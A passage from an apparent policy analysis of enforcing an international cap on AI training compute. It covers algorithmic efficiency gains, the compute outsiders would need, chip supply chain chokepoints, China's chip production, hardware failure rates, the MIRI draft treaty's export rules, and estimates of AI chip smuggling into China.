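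In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gains depend on scale. They took a small modern language model, replaced its improvements with older techniques one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, brought the total to a factor of about 76, whereas the historical record had seemed to imply 22,000.

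They then compared models of several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, was about eight times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one, so its advantage grew with compute. If the trend continues up to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, efficiency has improved about 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this improvement comes from the Transformer and from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. At 10^16 FLOP, the total improvement could be as little as twentyfold.

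Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from better algorithms, and that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress. The second effect would help an agreement work, but the evidence is thin. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the figures for larger models are extrapolated from much smaller ones. The figures also leave out post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened.

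Even if the finding holds, a coalition gains protection mainly against very small outsiders. Sixteen H100s complete a run of 10^18 FLOP in under three minutes. A state with 750 chips passes 10^22 FLOP in less than ten hours, so it is large enough to use all the gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to 2023. It would miss only gains that appear at scales it cannot reach.

Discovering new methods may be a greater obstacle. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A developer that cannot run large experiments cannot tell which innovations will fail. Followers have so far avoided much of this experimentation by copying methods that the leaders had already tested, but after a halt they would have to discover and test new methods themselves.

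Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with different combinations of model design and dataset, using one published design and one public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. Better datasets cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12 over the period, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Moving from the oldest design and dataset to the newest pair cut it by an average factor of 1.57 a year. At that rate, the requirement falls only about fourfold in three years, and the outsider in the table would still need around 2,600 H100s.

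Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP and say they probably missed gains that appear at larger scales. They also suggest that careful data selection matters more for small models, which have less room for useless material. If so, an outsider with little compute would benefit from better data even if many of the new designs did not help it. Anyone can download the datasets in the experiment, but most were selected from the same archive of web pages, which limits this source of improvement.

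The blog post *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by Beren Millidge, also attributes most of the wider progress to data, although Millidge thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Leading companies now spend billions of dollars on specially made data and practice tasks for their models, according to Epoch AI. An outsider cannot copy this material unless somebody publishes or steals it, but may still get some of the benefit by training on the answers of models that used it.

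The experiments therefore point to slower progress than the historical estimates, at least for small models and the early stages of training. Epoch AI's author, who reviewed most of this evidence, still guesses that progress is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. A coalition would be unwise to rely on the low end. If it planned for threefold progress a year and the true rate was tenfold, then after three years an outsider would need only about 1/37 as many chips as the coalition expected.

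### Wider access and better performance

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), distinguish two effects of better methods. The access effect is that a given capability becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that the same compute produces a better model, so developers with the most compute can reach capabilities that nobody had before.

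If two developers use equally good methods and one has a hundred times as much compute, the difference between their models in Ho and Denain's equation is k × ln(100), or about 0.77 points on the capability scale. The frontier has been advancing by 0.55 points a year, so the smaller developer is about seventeen months behind. In the equation, better methods raise both models by the same amount, so the gap doesn't change. But the experiments on scale suggest that the larger developer gains more from new methods, which would widen the gap.

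A leading developer that keeps advancing can therefore stay ahead even while its older capabilities spread. It usually encounters a dangerous capability first and has some time to prepare defences before others can reproduce it. This is an argument for letting a few closely supervised developers continue, as a multinational consortium would.

A halt stops better methods from raising the parties' own performance (the performance effect), but those methods still reduce the compute that everyone else needs to reach a given level (the access effect). In the same equation, better methods alone add about 0.3 points a year, so a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would reach the level at which the parties stopped after about 2.6 years, without buying another chip. An outsider would then build the first model beyond that level, and the parties would have no experience with anything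 like it. The more of the progress in methods came from research that the parties have stopped, the longer this would take.

### Published and stolen models

An outsider that already has the parameters of a capable model does not need to train one. It needs enough memory to hold the parameters and enough chips to run the model at a useful speed. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so nine chips can hold the model and sixteen leave room for the text it is processing.

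Sixteen H100s would also run it quickly. The model uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word), at about two operations per parameter. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, the chips could produce around 20,000 tokens a second, enough for hundreds of simultaneous users. A cluster small enough to go unmonitored under the MIRI draft could therefore run a model whose training exceeded the draft's limit.

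In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that published models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading companies halted development at that point, an outsider could start about four months behind them for about half a million dollars. The lag is probably longer on tasks that benchmarks do not cover, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests.

Stealing a model removes even this lag. The parameters of a very large model fit on a few portable drives, and a thief who copies them gets the result of the training run without paying for it. Security at the leading companies therefore affects how much compute an outsider needs, and a halt would not make the existing files less worth stealing.

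Adapting a model to a new purpose, called fine-tuning, also takes little computation. Training requires about six operations per active parameter for each token, so fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on a billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly ten hours on sixteen H100s. Memory is a tighter constraint. Adjusting every parameter requires storing several additional numbers for each one, which could take more than a hundred chips. Developers often avoid this by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

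More ambitious post-training can raise a model's general abilities. Epoch AI cites estimates that individual techniques have been worth as much as a five- to thirtyfold increase in training compute, and that the gains of early reasoning models on some science and mathematics tests were equivalent to about a tenfold increase. Sixteen H100s would take about six months to reach the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, so an unmonitored group could do a good deal of work without exceeding it.

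An outsider can also use a published model as a "teacher" to train smaller models, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. But distillation alone cannot take an outsider far past the teacher's capabilities. One participant in the discussion of Scher's post argued that if low-compute models owe their efficiency mainly to distillation, someone must first train a large model, such as GPT-4.5, which took roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP. On this view, a halt on large training runs would also slow the decline in the compute needed for new capabilities, because outsiders would run out of better teachers.

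That dependence would weaken if existing models could do AI research themselves. An outsider could then use its chips to run many copies of a published or stolen model to develop better training methods. Progress would accelerate if each doubling of total research effort more than doubled the efficiency of training, and Epoch AI reports estimates above and below that threshold. Its analysis calls very sharp acceleration doubtful, since testing new methods would still require large training runs, but gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year of automating AI research. With a gain of that size, one H100 could do the equivalent of a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month.

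## Who makes AI chips, who holds them, and which states must join

Few outsiders can make their own AI chips. Almost all the world's supply comes from specialised companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Most steps in this supply chain are chokepoints, controlled by one or a few firms or states. An agreement that included all the suppliers could cut off new chips for most of the world. It could do much less about China, which is building its own supply chain, or about the millions of chips that customers already have.

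### From design to server

Chip production starts with a design, a set of files that specify the chip's circuits. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Google, Amazon and AMD also design many. None of the four owns a chip factory. Design is the easiest chokepoint to get around, because Huawei and several other Chinese companies already have working designs. But customers also need good software to use a chip efficiently, and Huawei's is years behind Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

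A factory uses a lithography machine to print the design onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that ASML does not ship EUV machines to China, although Chinese factories can still buy some of its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Without EUV, a factory can print a fine pattern in several passes on a DUV machine, but this takes longer and costs more. The Shanghai company SMEE announced a DUV machine in 2023, but no factory has put it into use.

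The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the part of an AI chip that does the calculations. In notes to its draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, MIRI says that most AI chips come from a single TSMC process, which probably runs in only two or three plants. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC. Heffernan cites an estimate by the American think tank Center for a New American Security that 26% of the chips from SMIC's comparable process work, against 90% at TSMC.

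Defects are especially costly for AI chips because the pieces of silicon, called dies, are so large. If defects are spread evenly, the share of working dies (the yield) falls exponentially with area:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the 137 mm² phone dies made on a production line work, only 12% would work at 800 mm², which is close to the largest size a factory can print. This drop is probably why Huawei's newest AI chip uses two dies of about 400 mm² each, while the previous one used two of about 665 mm².

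The logic dies need a constant supply of data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. All three have sold out, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. By contrast, AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic capacity in 2024 and 2025, so their designers could outbid makers of phones and computers for more of it.

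Packaging joins the memory and the logic dies on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC also does this for the leading chips, using its CoWoS method. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but the shortage eased within about a year as TSMC expanded. Assemblers then put the finished chips into servers. Many companies can do this, including Inspur in China, so server assembly is a weak chokepoint.

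| Step | Who controls it | How close China is to a replacement | What an outsider can do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Has its own designs, three to four years behind | Link together more of a weaker chip |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Probably after 2030 | Print in several passes on DUV machines |
| Advanced logic | TSMC | About half of TSMC's density until at least 2030 | Use more silicon and accept more waste |
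| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two generations behind, output growing quickly | Use slower memory |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Large packaging industry, but unproven on the largest chips | Build smaller, slower chips |
| Servers | Many companies | Already independent | Assemble its own |

Any other country outside the agreement would need longer than China, which has spent years and a great deal of money on these industries. A country with no chip industry would have to build every step of production from scratch or find a supplier willing to sell.

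Making a leading chip requires every step, so a coalition that fully controls one step can stop production of new leading chips. How soon production stops depends on the step. A customer whose order TSMC refused would run out of new chips within months. If ASML stopped selling machines, factories could keep using their existing machines for years, although these would eventually need parts and servicing.

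### China's separate chain

Huawei produces about 80% of the AI compute that Chinese chip designers supply. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips. Nvidia's chips are also more powerful on average. Huawei's would provide as much computing power as about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents from Nvidia.

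Memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else. Chinese firms bought more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. The year's production depends on several sources of memory:

| Ascend model | Chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably made in China |
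| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Both kinds of Ascend 950 have about half the computing speed of an H100. The 990,000 chips that probably use Chinese memory are therefore equivalent to roughly 500,000 H100e, which is a fair estimate of what Huawei could have made in 2026 without foreign memory. But most of these chips are 950PRs, designed for the stage of inference in which a model reads its prompt. Their slow memory makes them less useful for other work.

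The Chinese memory company CXMT is expanding quickly. Epoch AI cites forecasts that the number of wafers it starts each month for HBM will rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, if Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, it would make about a million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI divides the gap into two factors:

Nvidia's output ÷ Huawei's output = ratio of usable memory × ratio of compute per gigabyte of memory

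In 2026 the two ratios are 73 and 2.7, which multiply to a gap of almost 200-fold. In 2028 they are about 11 and 9, for a gap of about 100-fold. More memory will help Huawei less over time because Nvidia will do far more computing with each gigabyte.

Huawei hopes to overcome the low density of SMIC's chips by stacking two or more layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is trying this on phone chips first and plans to use it in Ascend chips from 2030. Dutch, Austrian and Japanese companies make most of the machines that bond the layers, and export controls do not cover these machines. Besi, a Dutch supplier, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. Stacks of three or more layers are much harder to make, and export controls already cover some of the tools they require.

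In November 2026, Epoch AI published a study of a large site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's chips. Its researchers used satellite images to work out when each building began operating, looking for signs such as spinning fans on the cooling towers. They estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment, and the compute from the power and the efficiency of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site had 19,000 H100e in June 2025 and 81,000 by August 2026, and should reach 141,000 in early 2028. The site's current capacity is 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, which SpaceX owns in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Another site in the same region is larger, with 123,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, and TikTok's owner ByteDance may own and use the chips there.

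Although these comparisons show that China is far behind in a race to build the most compute, it has enough to exceed the cap on training in the MIRI draft treaty. At 40% of peak speed, the chips at Horinger would perform 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training, in about nine hours, and 10^26 FLOP in five weeks. Huawei's software would probably slow both runs, but hardly enough to matter.

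In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But the whole world had only about 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If the parties to an agreement had capped their compute at its early 2026 level, a China outside the agreement could by 2030 be making about as much compute each year as the whole world had when the cap began.

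### The United States and its allies without China

A coalition of the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would control every chokepoint in the production of leading chips. It could deny new chips to almost any outsider, and no other country could supply replacements soon. The exception is China, the second-largest developer of AI, which would keep its existing chips and its own production and could continue even if the allies halted. Export controls have already made China's progress slower and more expensive, and the coalition probably couldn't achieve more than that without China's consent.

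Even that would require the allies to stay together. South Korea's absence would do the most damage at first, because Huawei is short of memory. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much foreign HBM in 2028 as it could get at home, its output would rise from just under one million H100e to about 11 million. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, but a South Korean government outside the coalition could let its companies sell the memory openly.

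Taiwan's absence would matter more later. Dies from TSMC would not help Huawei much while it lacked the memory to go with them, but by 2028 Huawei's weak chips are likely to hold it back as much as its memory supply. The Netherlands' absence would take longest to have an effect, because China would have to install EUV machines and learn to use them before it could make better chips.

The United States alone could also undo the coalition's work by selling finished chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

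### The United States and China together

The MIRI draft starts from an agreement between the United States and China, which would bring in the largest potential outsider and the only rival supply chain. Between them, the two countries have received about 82% of the world's new AI compute since 2022. They also have the leading chip designers, Micron's memory factories and several major makers of chipmaking equipment, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.

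The coalition is most likely to fail if Taiwan stays out, because most of the leading chip factories are there. An outsider with its own chip design could then ask TSMC to make and package the chips. It would still need memory, which South Korea could supply if it had also stayed out.

The United States already has some power over chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. On 16 November 2026, its Commerce Department ended a rule that had let chipmakers self-certify that advanced chips for Chinese designers needed no licence. TSMC and Samsung then began to pause some shipments to Chinese companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. An American-Chinese coalition could probably use similar rules against other customers, since TSMC and Samsung depend on American technology.

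This is less secure than membership, because it lasts only as long as the companies and their governments comply. But China claims Taiwan and is very unlikely to accept it signing as a state. Something like Taiwan's three-way arrangement with the nuclear inspectors looks more practical.

### Middle powers without either

If the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan acted without the United States or China, they would control EUV machines, the most advanced logic manufacturing and packaging, and most HBM. That is enough to stop most production of Nvidia's chips within months. On paper, these four medium-sized economies could stop American and Chinese stocks of leading chips from growing.

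The four could not take away the chips already delivered. The United States held about 75% of the world's frontier AI compute at the end of 2025, and its companies could keep training with it. It could also try to build a complete chip supply chain of its own from Micron, Intel and a TSMC factory in Arizona. China would continue with Huawei and SMIC, although the four could slow them down by withholding DUV machines, spare parts and the bonding tools Huawei needs for stacking. China would also suffer more economically. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts its exposure to disruptions in chip supply at 2.7 times that of the United States.

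This coalition would also fail without Taiwan. The others could still refuse to sell memory, but Micron would remain a supplier, and a ban on new lithography machines would take years to have much effect. Taiwan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defence, so neither seems likely to cut off American companies. They could more realistically use their position to press the two larger powers to negotiate.

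### Where the existing chips are

Epoch AI's import data, released in October 2026, shows that the United States has received 72% of new AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including the chips that China made itself. The American share rose from between 60% and 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces the figures.

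The method depends on companies packaging nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, which lets researchers follow the chips through customs records as they leave, as 何 (2026) explains in the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI adds estimates of domestic production. China's share is 18% when measured by number of chips rather than computing power, so the average chip in China is a little over half as powerful as the world average.

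Customs records are an imperfect guide to where chips are. A chip that crosses a border inside a server is usually recorded as a computer, so statistics on chip trade miss it. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) found that reported imports and domestic production together explained only about half of the chips the United States uses. Two countries may also record the same trade differently. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If a buyer secretly sends a server on to China, the records may still place it in Malaysia.

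Smuggling could noticeably affect China's share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's compute and over 4% of the world's. The figures for China's domestic production and data centers are also uncertain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the available data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound.

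The remaining 18% or so of the compute went to all other countries combined. Even 1% of the world's stock in January 2026 was about 150,000 H100e, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three weeks if it were all in one cluster. A coalition of the United States and China would therefore have to deal with several other places that already had enough chips to exceed its limits.

Many of these chips are in one country but belong to a company from another. Epoch AI estimates from company reports and sales data that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This is close to the American share of imports, but the two figures measure different things, because American cloud companies often build data centers abroad and some chips in the United States belong to smaller firms. The companies that use the chips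 may not own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of theirs in other countries, mostly in the Malaysian state of Johor.

The location of chips ultimately matters most for an agreement. If an American company owns a data center in a country outside the agreement, the United States can order the company to switch it off, and the company will probably obey. But the host government controls the building and could seize the chips if it wanted them badly enough. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can use them only as long as Malaysia and the owner allow it, so Malaysia's membership would put those chips within the coalition's reach even if China stayed out.

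### How fast an outsider's stock wears out

An outsider that cannot buy replacements will lose its chips as they fail. The best-known measurement is Meta's 2024 record of the faults that interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faulty chips stopped the run 148 times and faulty chip memory stopped it another 72 times. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year if every one of these faults had destroyed a chip.

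The real rate of permanent failure is probably lower, since technicians can fix some faults by restarting or repairing the hardware. But it could rise as the chips age, and an isolated outsider would find spare parts harder to get. At 9% a year, an outsider with 10,000 chips would have about 6,200 left after five years and 3,900 after ten. A coalition that relied on wear alone would have to wait more than seven years for half of the chips to fail.

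MIRI's notes describe the life of an AI chip as "typically only a few years", which is shorter than these figures suggest, partly because companies replace chips that still work. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala finds that each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance every year since 2023, so an old chip soon costs more in electricity and space than it is worth to a company with competitors. The world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, an outsider that began with 1% of the world's compute and bought no more would have less than 0.1% after two years.

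This kind of obsolescence depends on other people's progress. It makes an outsider less competitive, but it does not reduce the number of FLOP that its chips can perform. If the parties freeze the frontier, old chips remain as dangerous as they were on the day of the freeze. They actually become more dangerous if training methods keep improving. An outsider that starts with N chips, loses a share f of them each year and gains a factor a from better methods has, after t years, the equivalent of

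N × (1 − f)^t × a^t

of its original chips. With f at 9%, methods need to improve by only about 10% a year to make up for all the failures. At the lowest of the rates discussed earlier, Patel and Han's 1.57-fold a year, the stock would be worth about six times as much after five years. At threefold a year, it would be worth 150 times as much. Progress after a halt might be much slower, but it would have to stop almost completely before wear made an outsider's chips less of a threat.

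Old hardware uses more electricity for the same work, its memory may be too small for some new designs, and Nvidia could stop updating its software. These problems would be serious for a company that has to make a profit, but much less serious for a government that wants one large training run.

### Why the MIRI draft guards factories more closely than chips

The MIRI draft allows its parties to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to one another but bans sales of either to non-parties. Governments would normally approve chip sales between parties, because the buyer has to place the chips in monitored facilities. Equipment sales between parties would have no presumption of approval.

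MIRI gives two reasons for the difference. It expects chips to add to a country's capacity for only a few years, whereas a factory can produce them for many. It also worries that a state could join the agreement, build up its own supply chain with the other members' help, and then leave.

The evidence on failure weakens the first reason a little, since chips may stay useful for longer than MIRI assumes. The difference between a stock of chips and a factory is still very large. If 9% of an outsider's chips fail each year, a single purchase of 10,000 falls to about 6,200 after five years. A factory that makes 10,000 a year would by then have given its owner nearly 42,000, after failures. The stock would keep growing until losses matched production:

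final stock = yearly production ÷ yearly failure rate

At 9%, that is about eleven times the factory's yearly output. These figures assume that the factory can get materials, parts and repairs, which the coalition could also refuse to supply.

MIRI suggests enforcing the rules by monitoring the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fabrication of logic dies and every later step, as well as important equipment such as extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large amounts of fast memory and their specialised circuits, so factories could continue to make phone chips without much interference. If monitoring proved impossible or smuggling could not be prevented, MIRI would consider a ban on all new AI chips. The parties would then lose the use of those chips for permitted work, and inspectors would still have to check that factories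 had stopped making them.

The export ban alone would not stop non-parties from renting chips inside member states. MIRI accepts this because those chips would be monitored, but says the parties could forbid such rentals, and even access to AI models over the internet, if they needed to.

If a state gives notice that it is leaving, the other members will know from its register where its chips are. But 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so the twelve-month notice period protects the other members only if the departing state keeps its chips under inspection until that period ends. If it expelled the inspectors on the first day, it could finish several such runs before its withdrawal took legal effect.

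The other members could immediately stop selling chips to a state that left the agreement. If that state had its own chip factory, they would also have to shut it down, either by force or by refusing to service its machines and waiting for them to break down.

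## How chips and rented computing power reach excluded countries

A coalition that refuses to sell AI chips to outsiders must also stop its customers from passing the chips on or renting them out. The best-documented attempt to do this is by the United States, which has tried since October 2022, mostly through its own laws, to keep the most advanced chips away from China, one of the world's richest buyers.

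### Four years of American controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, announced on 7 October 2022 that exporters would need a licence to send China advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022), a legal commentary, noted that the controls were unilateral and that their long-term effect would depend greatly on whether the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar ones.

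Within a year, BIS had seen Chinese organisations obtain or access the chips through third countries. In October 2023 it extended the controls to weaker chips and more destinations, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes. Nvidia then sold China the H20, a slower chip that complied with the limits. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025.

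The broadest American plan, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, never took effect. It would have required licences worldwide and limited how much computing power many countries could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

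Policy on sales to China also changed direction several times. In July 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip there again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration wanted to keep China "addicted" to American technology. Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips* reports that two months later China's internet regulator told large Chinese companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for their market. In November the White House reportedly refused to let Nvidia sell a cut-down version of its newest design. CNA's *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* reports that Beijing told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips.

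President Trump then announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more memory. On 13 January 2026, BIS began to review applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires a laboratory test of every shipment and checks by the buyer on remote users, and it caps sales of each product to China at half the volume sold to US customers. The US government takes 25% of the revenue. An AFP report in HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* says these sales are hard to complete because approval is difficult and Beijing shows little enthusiasm.

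Large licensed sales could still matter more than smuggling. Each H200 counts as one H100 in computing power, so 660,000 H200s would match Epoch AI's central estimate of the total computing power smuggled into China through 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations considered the effect of selling China three million H200s.

### How restricted chips travel

An exporter can check the first sale of a chip much more easily than anything that happens afterwards. In a typical scheme, a company in a country that may legally buy the chips places an order and declares itself the final user. It or another intermediary then sends the chips on to China, and shell companies conceal who owns the buyer. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces such networks through public records, also found Chinese research institutions that bought restricted chips as part of larger contracts. The quantities it could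 document were small. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* puts the institutions' purchases at 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, over about half a year. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

The first sale may be legal. In November 2026, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China, turned up in a Shanghai data center. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled the rack, traced its serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia and said it had delivered the rack there as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte had the necessary permits and a signed agreement against resale to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

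Third countries differ in how much they help enforce American export controls. Malaysia began requiring permits in 2025 for the export or transit of advanced American AI chips. In October 2026, its customs officers seized 30 servers, declared as electric components, at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that officials linked the servers to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, one involving 72 servers. But according to The Rakyat Post, the Malaysian government admits that it has no specific law to stop physical re-exports. Singapore has charged four people and four companies with fraud over false claims about who would use servers, but says that it does not enforce unilateral American controls, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*.

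American enforcement has been slow as well. In 2024 BIS began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company it suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. BIS asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that in November 2026 the company was still not on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist. President Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia says it saw no evidence of smuggling.

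Prices help explain why buyers take the risk. The legal H20s cost China about $80,000 per H100e of computing power. The servers in the largest American smuggling case cost about $18,000 per H100e at the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices are up to twice the manufacturer's, which would bring the cost to at most about $35,000. The H20's fast memory makes it better at inference than this comparison suggests, but a company training a model could save more than half by buying on the grey market. Doing so would not break Chinese law, which does not prohibit the sale of chips that the United States controls.

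### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling in 2024 and 2025. One starts where chips leave legal supply chains, and the other starts with the dealers who sell them in China.

The first estimate draws on indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100e in total. Two cases account for almost 90% of this. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The other is Megaspeed, which imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia could later find only about 86,000 at its sites. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, so the calculation has to discount them before it allows for undetected smuggling:

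smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then reduces the total by about a fifth to account for reporting errors. Using the midpoints of these ranges leaves about 150,000 H100 equivalents. If investigators detect 25% of all smuggling, the true total is around 600,000. It would be 1.5 million if they detect 10%, and 190,000 if they detect 80%. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a similar result, with a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

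The answer therefore depends largely on the detection rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI chose its central value of 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because a company caught once leaves records of its earlier deals.

The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, some offering a few dozen chips and others filling orders for thousands. Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 dealers operated that year, that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and that roughly a fifth of smuggled chips bypassed dealers. This gives a median of 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

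Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from both simulations, giving more weight to the first because indictments contain specific quantities. This produced the median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of the computing power in China at the low end and more than half at the high end. The combined interval is narrower than either original interval, which is justified only if the two estimates make independent errors, but some of the same cases appear in both.

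Other researchers have produced lower figures. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published an estimate for 2024 in June 2025, and ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. The medians compare as follows:

| | CNAS (2024) and ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| Chips in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e in 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
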